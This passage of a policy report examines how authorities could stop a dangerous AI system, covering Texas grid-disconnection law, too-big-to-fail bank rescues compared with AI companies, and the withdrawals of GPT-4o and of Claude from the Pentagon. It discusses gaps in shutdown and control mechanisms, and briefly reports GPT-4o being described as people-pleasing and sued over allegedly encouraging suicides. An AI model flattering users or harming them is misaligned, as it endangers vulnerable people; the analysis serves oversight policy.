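| Disconnection | Non-critical users connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | Operators are already cutting customers off | Accept a cut by the local electricity company |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with enough backup generation | ERCOT has used nearly all its market measures | Run the generators or reduce demand |
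| Paid reduction | Users of at least 75 MW that sign up | ERCOT expects an emergency and gives at least 24 hours' notice | Stay at reduced demand until the emergency ends or it is safe to return |

The disconnection rule is the closest thing to an external off switch. The local electricity company must have a protocol for cutting off each new customer and must make sure any necessary equipment is in place before connecting them. It should consult the customer where feasible so that the two can reduce demand in an orderly way, but the law does not require the customer's consent.

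Accounts differ on how large a site must be for this rule to apply. Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 MW, but Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says the rule covers all non-critical customers served at transmission voltage, the high voltage used to carry power long distances. The law's wording supports Butler Snow's account, because the 75 MW figure appears only in other provisions.

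The rule leaves out every data centre connected by the end of 2025. It also exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities, so an AI site classed as a critical industrial customer would no longer need to have the switch. Lawmakers wrote the exemption to protect dangerous plants from losing power suddenly. If an AI site were itself the danger, the exemption would increase that danger by removing a way to shut the site down.

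### Why backup generators matter

The backup order applies to sites whose own generators can supply at least half their demand but cannot send power to the grid. ERCOT can have the local power company tell such a site either to start its generators or to use less power. Both options free the same amount of grid electricity for other people.

Senate Bill 6 gives Texas a dependable way to take a large data centre off the grid, but not necessarily a way to stop a dangerous AI system running there. A site that starts its generators goes on computing, as Yandex's did in Mäntsälä. Disconnecting a site doesn't stop the computing either if its generators can carry the whole load.

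The law requires large customers to tell their electricity company what backup generation they have, and the company must pass this on to ERCOT. A safety regulator with access to those records could work out which sites a grid cut would stop and which would keep running until someone stopped their fuel deliveries. The law does not require anyone to find out what heat or other services would stop along with a site.

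Officials have even less control over the power supply of sites with no grid connection. The American Public Power Association notes that these sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, although they may still have to register with the Public Utility Commission. If Texas makes connecting to the grid too burdensome, some developers may build their own power plants instead. Grid operators would welcome the lower demand, but they couldn't cut power to these sites if an official needed to stop the servers.

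### Putting the law into practice

The Public Utility Commission split implementation of the law into five projects, according to Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*. They cover matters such as connection standards and data centres built beside existing power stations. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data centre next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). That order could become a model for similar sites.

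Requests to connect to the grid grew much faster than the rules. By June 2026 large users had asked to connect 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centres, according to Utility Dive. By August the queue had reached 474 GW, almost seven times the demand on the worst night of 2021. Developers will never build much of this, since some apply in several places for the same project, but the size of the queue explains why officials became alarmed.

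Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the Texas interconnection queue and paused new data centre connections during the audit. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could be refused access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. ERCOT and the commission had already asked for more authority over data centres in July, as *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports.

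The commission adopted its connection standards on 18 September. They were milder than the draft it had published in March. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, says the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach their construction milestones.

Texas has shown that a government has the most influence over a data centre before the site connects to the grid. An owner waiting for power has a strong reason to accept conditions, which could include a tested plan for replacing the heat the site supplies.

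### When the grid relies on data centres

A grid can also come to depend on data centres using less power in an emergency. ERCOT now offers large customers a way to connect if they agree to reduce their demand when local lines are full. NERC lowered its forecast of the demand Texas would have to meet in summer 2026 by 3.7 GW, or 4.6%, largely because it treats data centres and other flexible users as customers that operators can interrupt.

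This sort of dependence should not make a site harder to close. Suppose a 500 MW data centre has promised to drop to 100 MW in an emergency. The grid operator is counting on a reduction of 400 MW, and closing the site would free 500 MW every day of the year. Other customers might have to pay more towards the wires, as in Stokmarknes, but they would have more electricity. The exception would be if the site's own generators also supplied the grid and the closure order stopped them too.

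A sudden closure can cause trouble, however. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia led data centres using about 1,500 MW to switch to backup supplies almost at once, leaving grid operators with a sudden surplus. In July 2026 Texas approved rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, says the rules are meant to avoid cascading power outages. In DiGangi's *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (2026), a staff member at the state's Public Utility Commission says the risk grows with each new large computing site.

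An official closing a very large AI site should therefore warn the grid operator first and, if the danger allows, reduce the load in steps. That might take minutes, compared with years in other cases. If even minutes were too long, the grid operator would need to know in advance how much demand the grid could safely lose at once.

Relying on promised reductions creates a different risk, because the site may not make them. Its owner might accept the penalty in order to finish valuable work, or the software that controls the servers might malfunction or fail to act on the request. The operators would then have to cut off other customers to make up the missing 400 MW. A switch controlled by the local electricity company is safer because it works without the site's cooperation.

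## Banks considered too big to fail, and the comparison with AI companies

Texas electricity companies keep lists of customers they try not to disconnect. American bank regulators had an unofficial list too. In 1984, one of them told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. After rescuing many more banks in 2008, governments spent over a decade preparing ways to close a large one safely. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse but chose not to use it when the bank collapsed in 2023.

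Investors and politicians now ask whether AI companies have also become too big to fail. They are asking about a company's survival, which is separate from whether its AI keeps running. A new owner can keep running a bankrupt company's models, and a company can withdraw a model within hours even when its finances are healthy.

### Why governments rescue banks

Banks hold the money people use to pay rent and wages, so closing one can stop payments that have nothing to do with its bad loans. Businesses may lose credit they were counting on. Other banks may have lent money to the closed bank, and their losses can make them fail too.

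A bank lends out most of its deposits for years but promises to repay depositors on demand. If depositors fear that it will fail, each of them does best by withdrawing first, and enough withdrawals can ruin a bank that could otherwise have paid everyone. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, describes how a run can start in a town whose factory has closed. Laid-off workers draw on their savings, and everyone else begins to worry that the bank will run out of cash. Such runs have become rare, partly because the US government now insures deposits up to $250,000, which fully covers 99% of accounts.

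Banks also have little of their owners' money to absorb losses. The share of its assets that a bank can lose before it becomes insolvent depends on its leverage, or how many times larger its assets are than its owners' capital:

Loss that wipes out the owners = 1 ÷ leverage

According to a column by the economist Gary Smith, quoted by Mind Matters, leverage in 2008 was at least 10 at commercial banks, 20 at the insurer AIG and 30 to 40 at investment banks. At leverage of 40, a 2.5% fall in the value of a bank's assets is enough to wipe out its equity.

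### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets. It had bought roughly $1 billion of oil and gas loans from a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Insurance covered only about a tenth of Continental's deposits, and much of the rest came from foreign banks and companies that could withdraw by telex. In May 1984 a rumour of bankruptcy started a run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, however large. The FDIC later took an 80% stake in the bank and removed its senior managers.

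At a congressional hearing that September, the regulator of national banks, Todd Conover, conceded that the eleven largest would get similar treatment. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country had "a new kind of bank" called too big to fail, an existing phrase that the hearing made famous.

Regulators had defended the rescue by pointing out that nearly 2,300 other banks had money in Continental, and that 66 of them had more there than their entire capital. Congressional staff later calculated that 27 banks would have become insolvent if Continental's creditors had lost 60% of their money, and none if they had lost 10%. The FDIC lost about $1.1 billion, or less than 3% of Continental's assets. The danger to other banks was probably smaller than officials had feared, but they could not have known the final losses in May 1984, and frightened depositors would have withdrawn their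 money before anyone could calculate them.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In March 2008 the US government helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Six months later it let a larger one, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt with more than $600 billion in debts. One money market fund had put just over 1% of its assets into Lehman's debt. Savers had treated the fund as if it were as safe as a bank account, but within two days its investors asked for most of their money back. The run spread to similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them.

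The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG. The insurer had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and it owed them more collateral as the prices of those securities fell. If it had stopped paying, banks that thought they were covered would have taken the losses. The Open Markets Institute puts the full cost of the rescue at more than $270 billion in today's money.

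Federal Reserve officials have said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball disputed this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), arguing that Lehman had enough collateral and that anger over earlier rescues influenced officials. The Open Markets Institute also considers that anger central to the decision. If they are right, public hostility can make a government allow a failure, but only until people see the consequences.

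Some of Lehman's work continued after it went bankrupt. Within a week, Barclays, a British bank, bought its main American business and took on about 10,000 employees, many of whom kept doing the same jobs at the same desks.

### Moral hazard and the value of being large

Rescues create moral hazard, which means people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $96 of debt and $4 of its owners' money. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, for an average loss of $1. The owners gain $10 if the bet succeeds but lose only their $4 if it fails, so they gain $3 on average. Lenders bear the other $8 of the loss. If lenders expected this, they would charge more interest or refuse to lend, and the bet would no longer be worth making. But they have no reason to do either if they expect taxpayers to repay them.

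Investors quickly saw the value of this protection. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990), Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that shares in the eleven banks rose about 1.3% more than expected after Conover's testimony, while shares in banks outside the group fell.

Some evidence also suggests that banks deliberately grew to gain protection. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (2013), Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. Eight of these deals took the buyer past $100 billion in assets, a size many people assumed would guarantee a rescue. In total, the buyers paid at least $15 billion more for these eight deals than the prices in other mergers would suggest. Some of that money may have been for other benefits they expected from being that large.

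Protected banks can also borrow more cheaply. An interest rate a quarter of a percentage point lower saves $2.5 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that expected government support was worth $15 billion to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011–12, and $90 billion to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area. The ranges are wide because it is hard to separate expected support from other reasons lenders trust large banks. GAO, the congressional audit office, tried 42 statistical models the same year. In all of them, large American banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller banks with similar risks during the 2008 crisis, but in more than half, the large banks paid more from 2011 to 2013.

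### Making closure believable

After 2008, governments wanted lenders to believe that a failing bank would be closed. Nobody would trust a promise of no more rescues if rescuing a bank still looked safer than closing it, so the reforms tried to make closure less damaging.

Large banks must now write resolution plans, which set out how to close the bank while its essential functions continue. The plans identify the services customers could not do without and the staff, computers and contracts those services need. Regulators also gained stronger powers to transfer deposits and critical functions over a weekend to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank.

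Britain added ring-fencing, which separates ordinary banking from riskier business. Since 2019 its largest banks have had to keep household deposits in a company with its own capital and board, so that trading losses are less likely to reach those deposits.

The biggest banks must also issue debt designed to absorb losses. For example, a bank with $100 of assets might be funded by $85 of deposits, $10 of this debt and $5 of its owners' money. If it loses $12, the owners lose their $5 and the debt holders lose $7. Regulators convert the remaining $3 of debt into shares, so the former debt holders own the bank and the depositors lose nothing. A loss of more than $15 would reach the deposits.

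A 2021 evaluation of the reforms by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and finance ministries, concluded that large banks had become safer and easier to close, and that the reforms' benefits outweighed their costs. The banks' funding advantage had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared, which suggests that some lenders still expected rescues. The board also noted that governments had continued to support some failing banks. None of the world's largest banks had yet needed closing under the new system, so the evaluation could not show whether a government would close one.

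### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Credit Suisse was one of about thirty banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs in deposits in the last three months of 2022. The bank still met its capital requirements. In March 2023 its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the run resumed.

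The Swiss regulator had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse that would have wiped out its shareholders and converted more than 50 billion francs of its bonds into new capital. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and backed 100 billion francs of central bank loans.

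Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, later said that the plan was legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. She feared that it would set off an international crisis, because investors were already nervous after bank failures in the United States. Nobody had ever closed a bank of this importance in this way. It was also unclear how American securities law would apply to the converted bonds. Swiss law did not yet provide government-backed loans as large as the bank would need when it reopened on Monday. This is a weaker explanation for not using the plan, since ministers used emergency powers to provide such loans for the takeover.

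The Swiss authorities also had a buyer. An October 2023 review by the Financial Stability Board found that the resolution plan for Credit Suisse had been a workable alternative to the sale, so having it may have strengthened the government's position in the negotiations. But the takeover left Switzerland with a combined bank that would be even harder to close than Credit Suisse, with assets of about twice the country's annual output.

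Silicon Valley Bank in California was much smaller and not subject to the strictest rules. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their value fell when rates rose. Nearly 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, according to the Open Markets Institute, and many belonged to technology companies that followed the same investors. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. The FDIC closed the bank the next day.

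Regulators then guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, but not its shares or bonds. A bridge bank opened on Monday, and First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. The Open Markets Institute calls the guarantee a hidden $20 billion rescue of rich depositors. It argues that the failure posed no real risk to other banks, because Silicon Valley Bank and three others that failed that spring had only 2.5% of the US market between them. But the institute also says that Silicon Valley Bank's collapse triggered the run on First Republic, one of those three, so the regulators had some basis for their fear.

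The bank's British business was easier to deal with. The Bank of England had required it to become a separate company in 2022, with its own capital. HSBC bought it for £1 over the same weekend, and British taxpayers paid nothing. This small case suggests that legal separation helps when there is almost no time to act.

| | Owners | Depositors and lenders | Main services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Lost nearly everything | Protected | Continued |
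| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Lost everything | Heavy losses | Partly continued under buyers |
| AIG, 2008 | Kept about a fifth | Protected | Continued |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Lost everything | Depositors protected, bondholders not | Continued under a buyer |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Received 3 billion francs | Depositors protected, some bondholders lost everything | Continued under a buyer |

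Bank owners often lost nearly everything while the banks' services continued. Governments were much more willing to let a bank fail as a company than to let its payments stop or its depositors lose money.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help pay for AI infrastructure. She meant a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. Lenders worry about how long the chips will remain useful. *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?*, published by cafetechinenglish, reports that Friar said financing would be much easier if the chips lasted six or seven years.

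Her remark caused an uproar, and within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had obscured her point. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that at least four other American companies were developing comparable models, so others would replace any that failed. By 7 November officials were saying that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected the idea, writing that if the company made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*.

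The refusal was clear, but it was easy for the government to make because OpenAI was not failing at the time. A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. A president who believed that might find it hard to keep the promise.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if it is never rescued. Politicians who fear a stock market crash have a reason to keep giving the industry permits and favourable rules. Investors may also lend more readily if they expect the government to step in, an advantage similar to the one large banks have. OpenAI's many deals also give other companies and foreign governments a stake in its survival. Investors had been free to assume that the government would step in, and Leicht thinks Friar's remark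 damaged OpenAI's position by making the government deny it.

He doubts that a rescue was ever likely. OpenAI has few employees, voters dislike AI, and other companies could find uses for its data centres. A crash might also undermine the claim that AI was important enough to save. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the tech journalist Shakeel Hashim, who takes the opposite view. He argues that if politicians really believe losing the AI race to China would be a catastrophe, public funding would naturally follow.

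### Would the losses spread?

In response to fears of another 2008, Smith argues that most large technology companies have little or no debt, so those that OpenAI owes money could absorb the loss. The Open Markets Institute reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. People don't keep their wages in accounts at technology companies such as Nvidia, so an ordinary bankruptcy court could spend months on such a company's case without interrupting people's payments. General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy within weeks in 2009, although together they needed about $80 billion of government money.

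Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Axios that companies had used Nvidia chips as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If OpenAI failed, demand for chips could fall, leaving lenders with collateral worth much less than they had assumed. Singh still thought the government would let OpenAI fail.

Whether this would bring down a lender depends on how much of its assets it had lent to AI companies. Suppose a lender's assets are ten times its capital, so losing 10% of them ruins it, and AI loans repay only half their value. If AI loans make up 5% of its assets, it loses 2.5% of its assets, or a quarter of its capital, and survives. If they make up 20%, it loses 10% and fails. Smith's answer is convincing for Microsoft or Google, but not necessarily for private credit funds and the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The Open Markets Institute says the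 surge in borrowing began in earnest only in late 2025, around when he was writing, and that poor disclosure makes the risk hard to measure.

The institute argues partly that AI is too unreliable and unprofitable to be worth saving. That argument has weakened as the models have improved, and people depend more on AI as it becomes more useful. The companies that run AI also host systems for hospitals, airports and governments, so somebody may argue that the AI business must survive to protect those systems. The institute has a better reply to this, which is to separate ownership of the AI and cloud businesses and treat cloud services as a utility. That would also make it easier for a safety official to stop the AI without interrupting a hospital's records.

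### Government help in 2026

In November 2026 President Trump intervened at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind the AI boom, although the company was nowhere near failing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, and AI shares fell. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump and his advisers pressed the board to reinstate him. The board did so on 23 November, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7% that day.

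Trump later said he had averted a market collapse (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). Chittum (2026), in *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, leaves open whether Huang's departure caused the fall or whether existing worries about AI gave his supporters an argument. Critics including Senator Bernie Sanders linked the episode to a future bailout, according to *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (Common Dreams, 2026).

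The episode shows how quickly a falling market can draw a president into a company's affairs. An official who wanted to withdraw a leading company's most profitable model could expect similar attention. However, nobody was proposing to stop an AI system, and US officials had told the board that Huang was not a security risk, so the government was not knowingly accepting a danger.

The government may also acquire a direct financial interest. The Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give the United States 5% of their shares (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*). In an interview published in October, Trump ruled out nationalising the companies but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI was worth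 about $840 billion in early 2026, so a 5% stake would be worth $42 billion. If an order to stop a model cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $8.4 billion on its shares. That is small beside the federal budget, but the Dutch cabinet raised its limit on Groningen's gas partly to help its budget. A stake would give American officials a similar reason to hesitate before stopping a model.

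Some critics think a rescue has already begun by other means. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November a covert bailout, though they acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly promise one. They also object to the White House urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Whether or not such a limit counts as a bailout, it creates moral hazard, because a company that pays less when its AI breaks into other people's computers has less reason to prevent the break-ins.

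The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, wants Democrats to reject any AI bailout in advance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). The history of bank rescues suggests that people will believe such a promise only if the government has also prepared for an AI company to fail.

### A failed company and a running model

A company's creditors want their money back, and switching off its computers seldom helps them get it. The bitcoin mine in Stokmarknes kept running for a year after its owner went bankrupt. Core Scientific, a large American bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept operating, and emerged from bankruptcy thirteen months later. It then began converting some of its sites for AI.

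*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. The owners would lose their investment, but the AI would keep running. A town that took heat from their servers might notice no change except the supplier's name.

Bankruptcy is no substitute for a shutdown and may make one harder. A dangerous model could be among a failed company's most valuable assets, so an administrator acting for the creditors would have a reason to sell it, perhaps to several buyers. A safety official would then have to deal with new owners and find more copies.

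A company with several models can also lose one and survive, much as a bank can close a trading desk. Anthropic remained in business after withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The claim that the economy needs OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore not by itself an argument against stopping one of their models, but it becomes one if most of the company's income depends on that model.

### Bank reforms for a town that needs the heat

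Ring-fencing a bundled service would mean having somebody other than the AI company own the heat pumps, reserve boilers and pipes. In Odense, the city's heating company already owns the heat pumps beside Meta's data centre. In Pikalyovo, by contrast, the factory's owner also owned the power station, so the town lost its hot water when the business got into trouble.

Separate ownership would achieve little if the boilers still needed the site's electricity or software. Banks had a similar problem with shared staff and computers. Regulators had them write contracts requiring one part of the group to keep serving another after a failure. A heating company could demand a similar contract covering power, access and software.

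A transfer plan would name the people who take over the heating equipment when the servers stop, and give them the legal right to enter the building and the money to buy fuel. A town can test such a plan much more easily than a bank regulator can. The heating company can ask the site to switch off its servers for a day in January and check whether the boilers keep the town warm. The mayor could then consult the temperature records the following year. Nobody could rehearse the failure of Credit Suisse, because news of the rehearsal might have started a run, so Swiss ministers had only an untried plan, which they doubted.

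The use of loss-absorbing debt in banking suggests that the AI company should set money aside before its site opens. In the earlier invented example, a closure cost $2.7 million if reserve boilers could heat every home, but more than $72 million if they could heat only 60% of them. A regulator could require a deposit equal to the expected cost. The company could then reduce its deposit by about $70 million by paying for enough boilers to heat every home, which would remove most of the benefit of being indispensable. If taxpayers always bought the replacement heat instead, the company would have no reason to pay for boilers.

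The Swiss takeover illustrates the risk of the easiest alternative, which is to hand the whole site to a larger AI company. An official faced with a dangerous site and a cold town might welcome such a company's offer to take over by Monday and keep everything running. The homes would stay warm, but unless the new owner stopped the model, the danger would remain and the town would depend on a more powerful company.

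## Withdrawing an AI model that people rely on: GPT-4o and Claude

If an AI site shuts down, a spare boiler can replace its heat but not the work its models do, such as analysing intelligence reports or keeping lonely people company. Withdrawing a model would not affect a town's heating, but it would take that work away from the people who depend on it. Two attempts to withdraw a model offer some evidence of what happens. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2025, agreed a day later to bring it back, and retired it in February 2026. Later that month the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to comply.

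Neither model was withdrawn out of a belief that it was about to cause a catastrophe, so we can't infer from either case how decision-makers would act if they believed that. Both models also kept running for other customers.

### GPT-4o disappears for a day

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT then had more than 700 million users, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers after GPT-5 backlash* (2025). As each account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, including GPT-4o. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had allowed no transition period. Old conversations opened in the new model.

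The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions on Reddit, where many users complained. Some told him that GPT-5 felt "dumber". They were partly right. Altman explained in a post, which Willison reproduced, that the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer each question had broken on launch day. Other users missed the old model's manner. The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* reports that they found GPT-4o more "human" and GPT-5 "clinical". One person wrote that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had removed at the same time, had been their only friend.

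Altman relented during the discussion and promised to restore GPT-4o for people on the $20-a-month Plus plan. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August every paying user had it back by default and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. The newsletter *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that he also called the abrupt removal a mistake.

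People who used ChatGPT without paying did not get GPT-4o back. The headline *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) suggests one reason for the difference. Subscribers could quickly cancel, whereas the residents of Youngstown had nothing to withhold from the company that closed their mill. It is unclear how many subscribers cancelled.

OpenAI could easily restore GPT-4o because it still had the model, needed only to assign servers to it, and had no serious danger to weigh against the complaints. A company that had withdrawn a model for safety reasons would find it harder to justify reversing its decision within a day, though it would face the same cancellations.

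### Why the second retirement held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and because they liked the model's warmth. It had since given its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, more personality and added settings that let users choose a friendlier tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI wanted to focus on the models most people used.

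If 0.1% of 700 million users chose GPT-4o, that was 700,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most users did not pay and so could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI still had little money at stake. If all 700,000 had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, it would have lost $14 million a month, out of more than $1 billion in revenue.

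Users protested again, TechRadar reports, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some tried to build their own substitutes. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had given 15 days' notice, which was short but much better than none. It also had six months to make the newer models more appealing, and most users had already moved to them. These changes happened together, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but the small number of remaining users probably made the protest much easier to ignore.

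People with some technical skill could also still use GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept the model in its API, the service that lets developers build its models into their own programs. This access made the retirement less painful, but it would have been a serious gap if GPT-4o had been dangerous.

People may have valued GPT-4o for something that was also one of its faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing. Several families had by then sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason for retiring it. Altman had written in August that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology (Tom's Guide,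 *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*). A user attached to one model may not accept any other as a replacement, whereas heat from a boiler can fully replace heat from a server.

Users' dependence therefore delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o by about six months but did not change OpenAI's decision. Users who switched to GPT-5.1 lost that model too, less than a month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

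### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

Claude was much harder to remove from the US military, because other systems had come to rely on it. Both sides accepted that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military contractors also built Claude into their own products. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence and is run by the software company Palantir.

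In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all the restrictions in its terms and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a product the military has lawfully bought. It said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a company "insert itself into the chain of command". A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the two categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case. According to CBS News, the Pentagon also argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already forbidden.

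Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and did not give the company a say in military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

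Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* describes that label as designed for threats from foreign adversaries. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that Claude was too important for the Pentagon to lose, even though the first treated it as too risky to use.

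Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and called the decision final, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

### Seven months to replace it

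The military needed Claude for a while. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that Trump gave the military six months to phase the model out, and that Hegseth announced Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon in the meantime. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any break would require "an orderly replacement".

The United States began bombing Iran the day after the ban, and two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in the strikes. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

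Rival models already existed, but the Pentagon still had to test and install them. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier.

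BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. An internal order of 6 March had given it at most 180 days, until 2 September, so it seems to have finished about a month late. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, but puts it at about two months, which does not fit these dates.

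Officials said the replacement worked well. Michael claimed that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had an interest in saying so, since Michael had helped bring about the ban and Palantir sells Maven to the military.

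One anonymous official was less satisfied, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the government's AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether Claude was better than the models that replaced it.

### Two courts reach different answers

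Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
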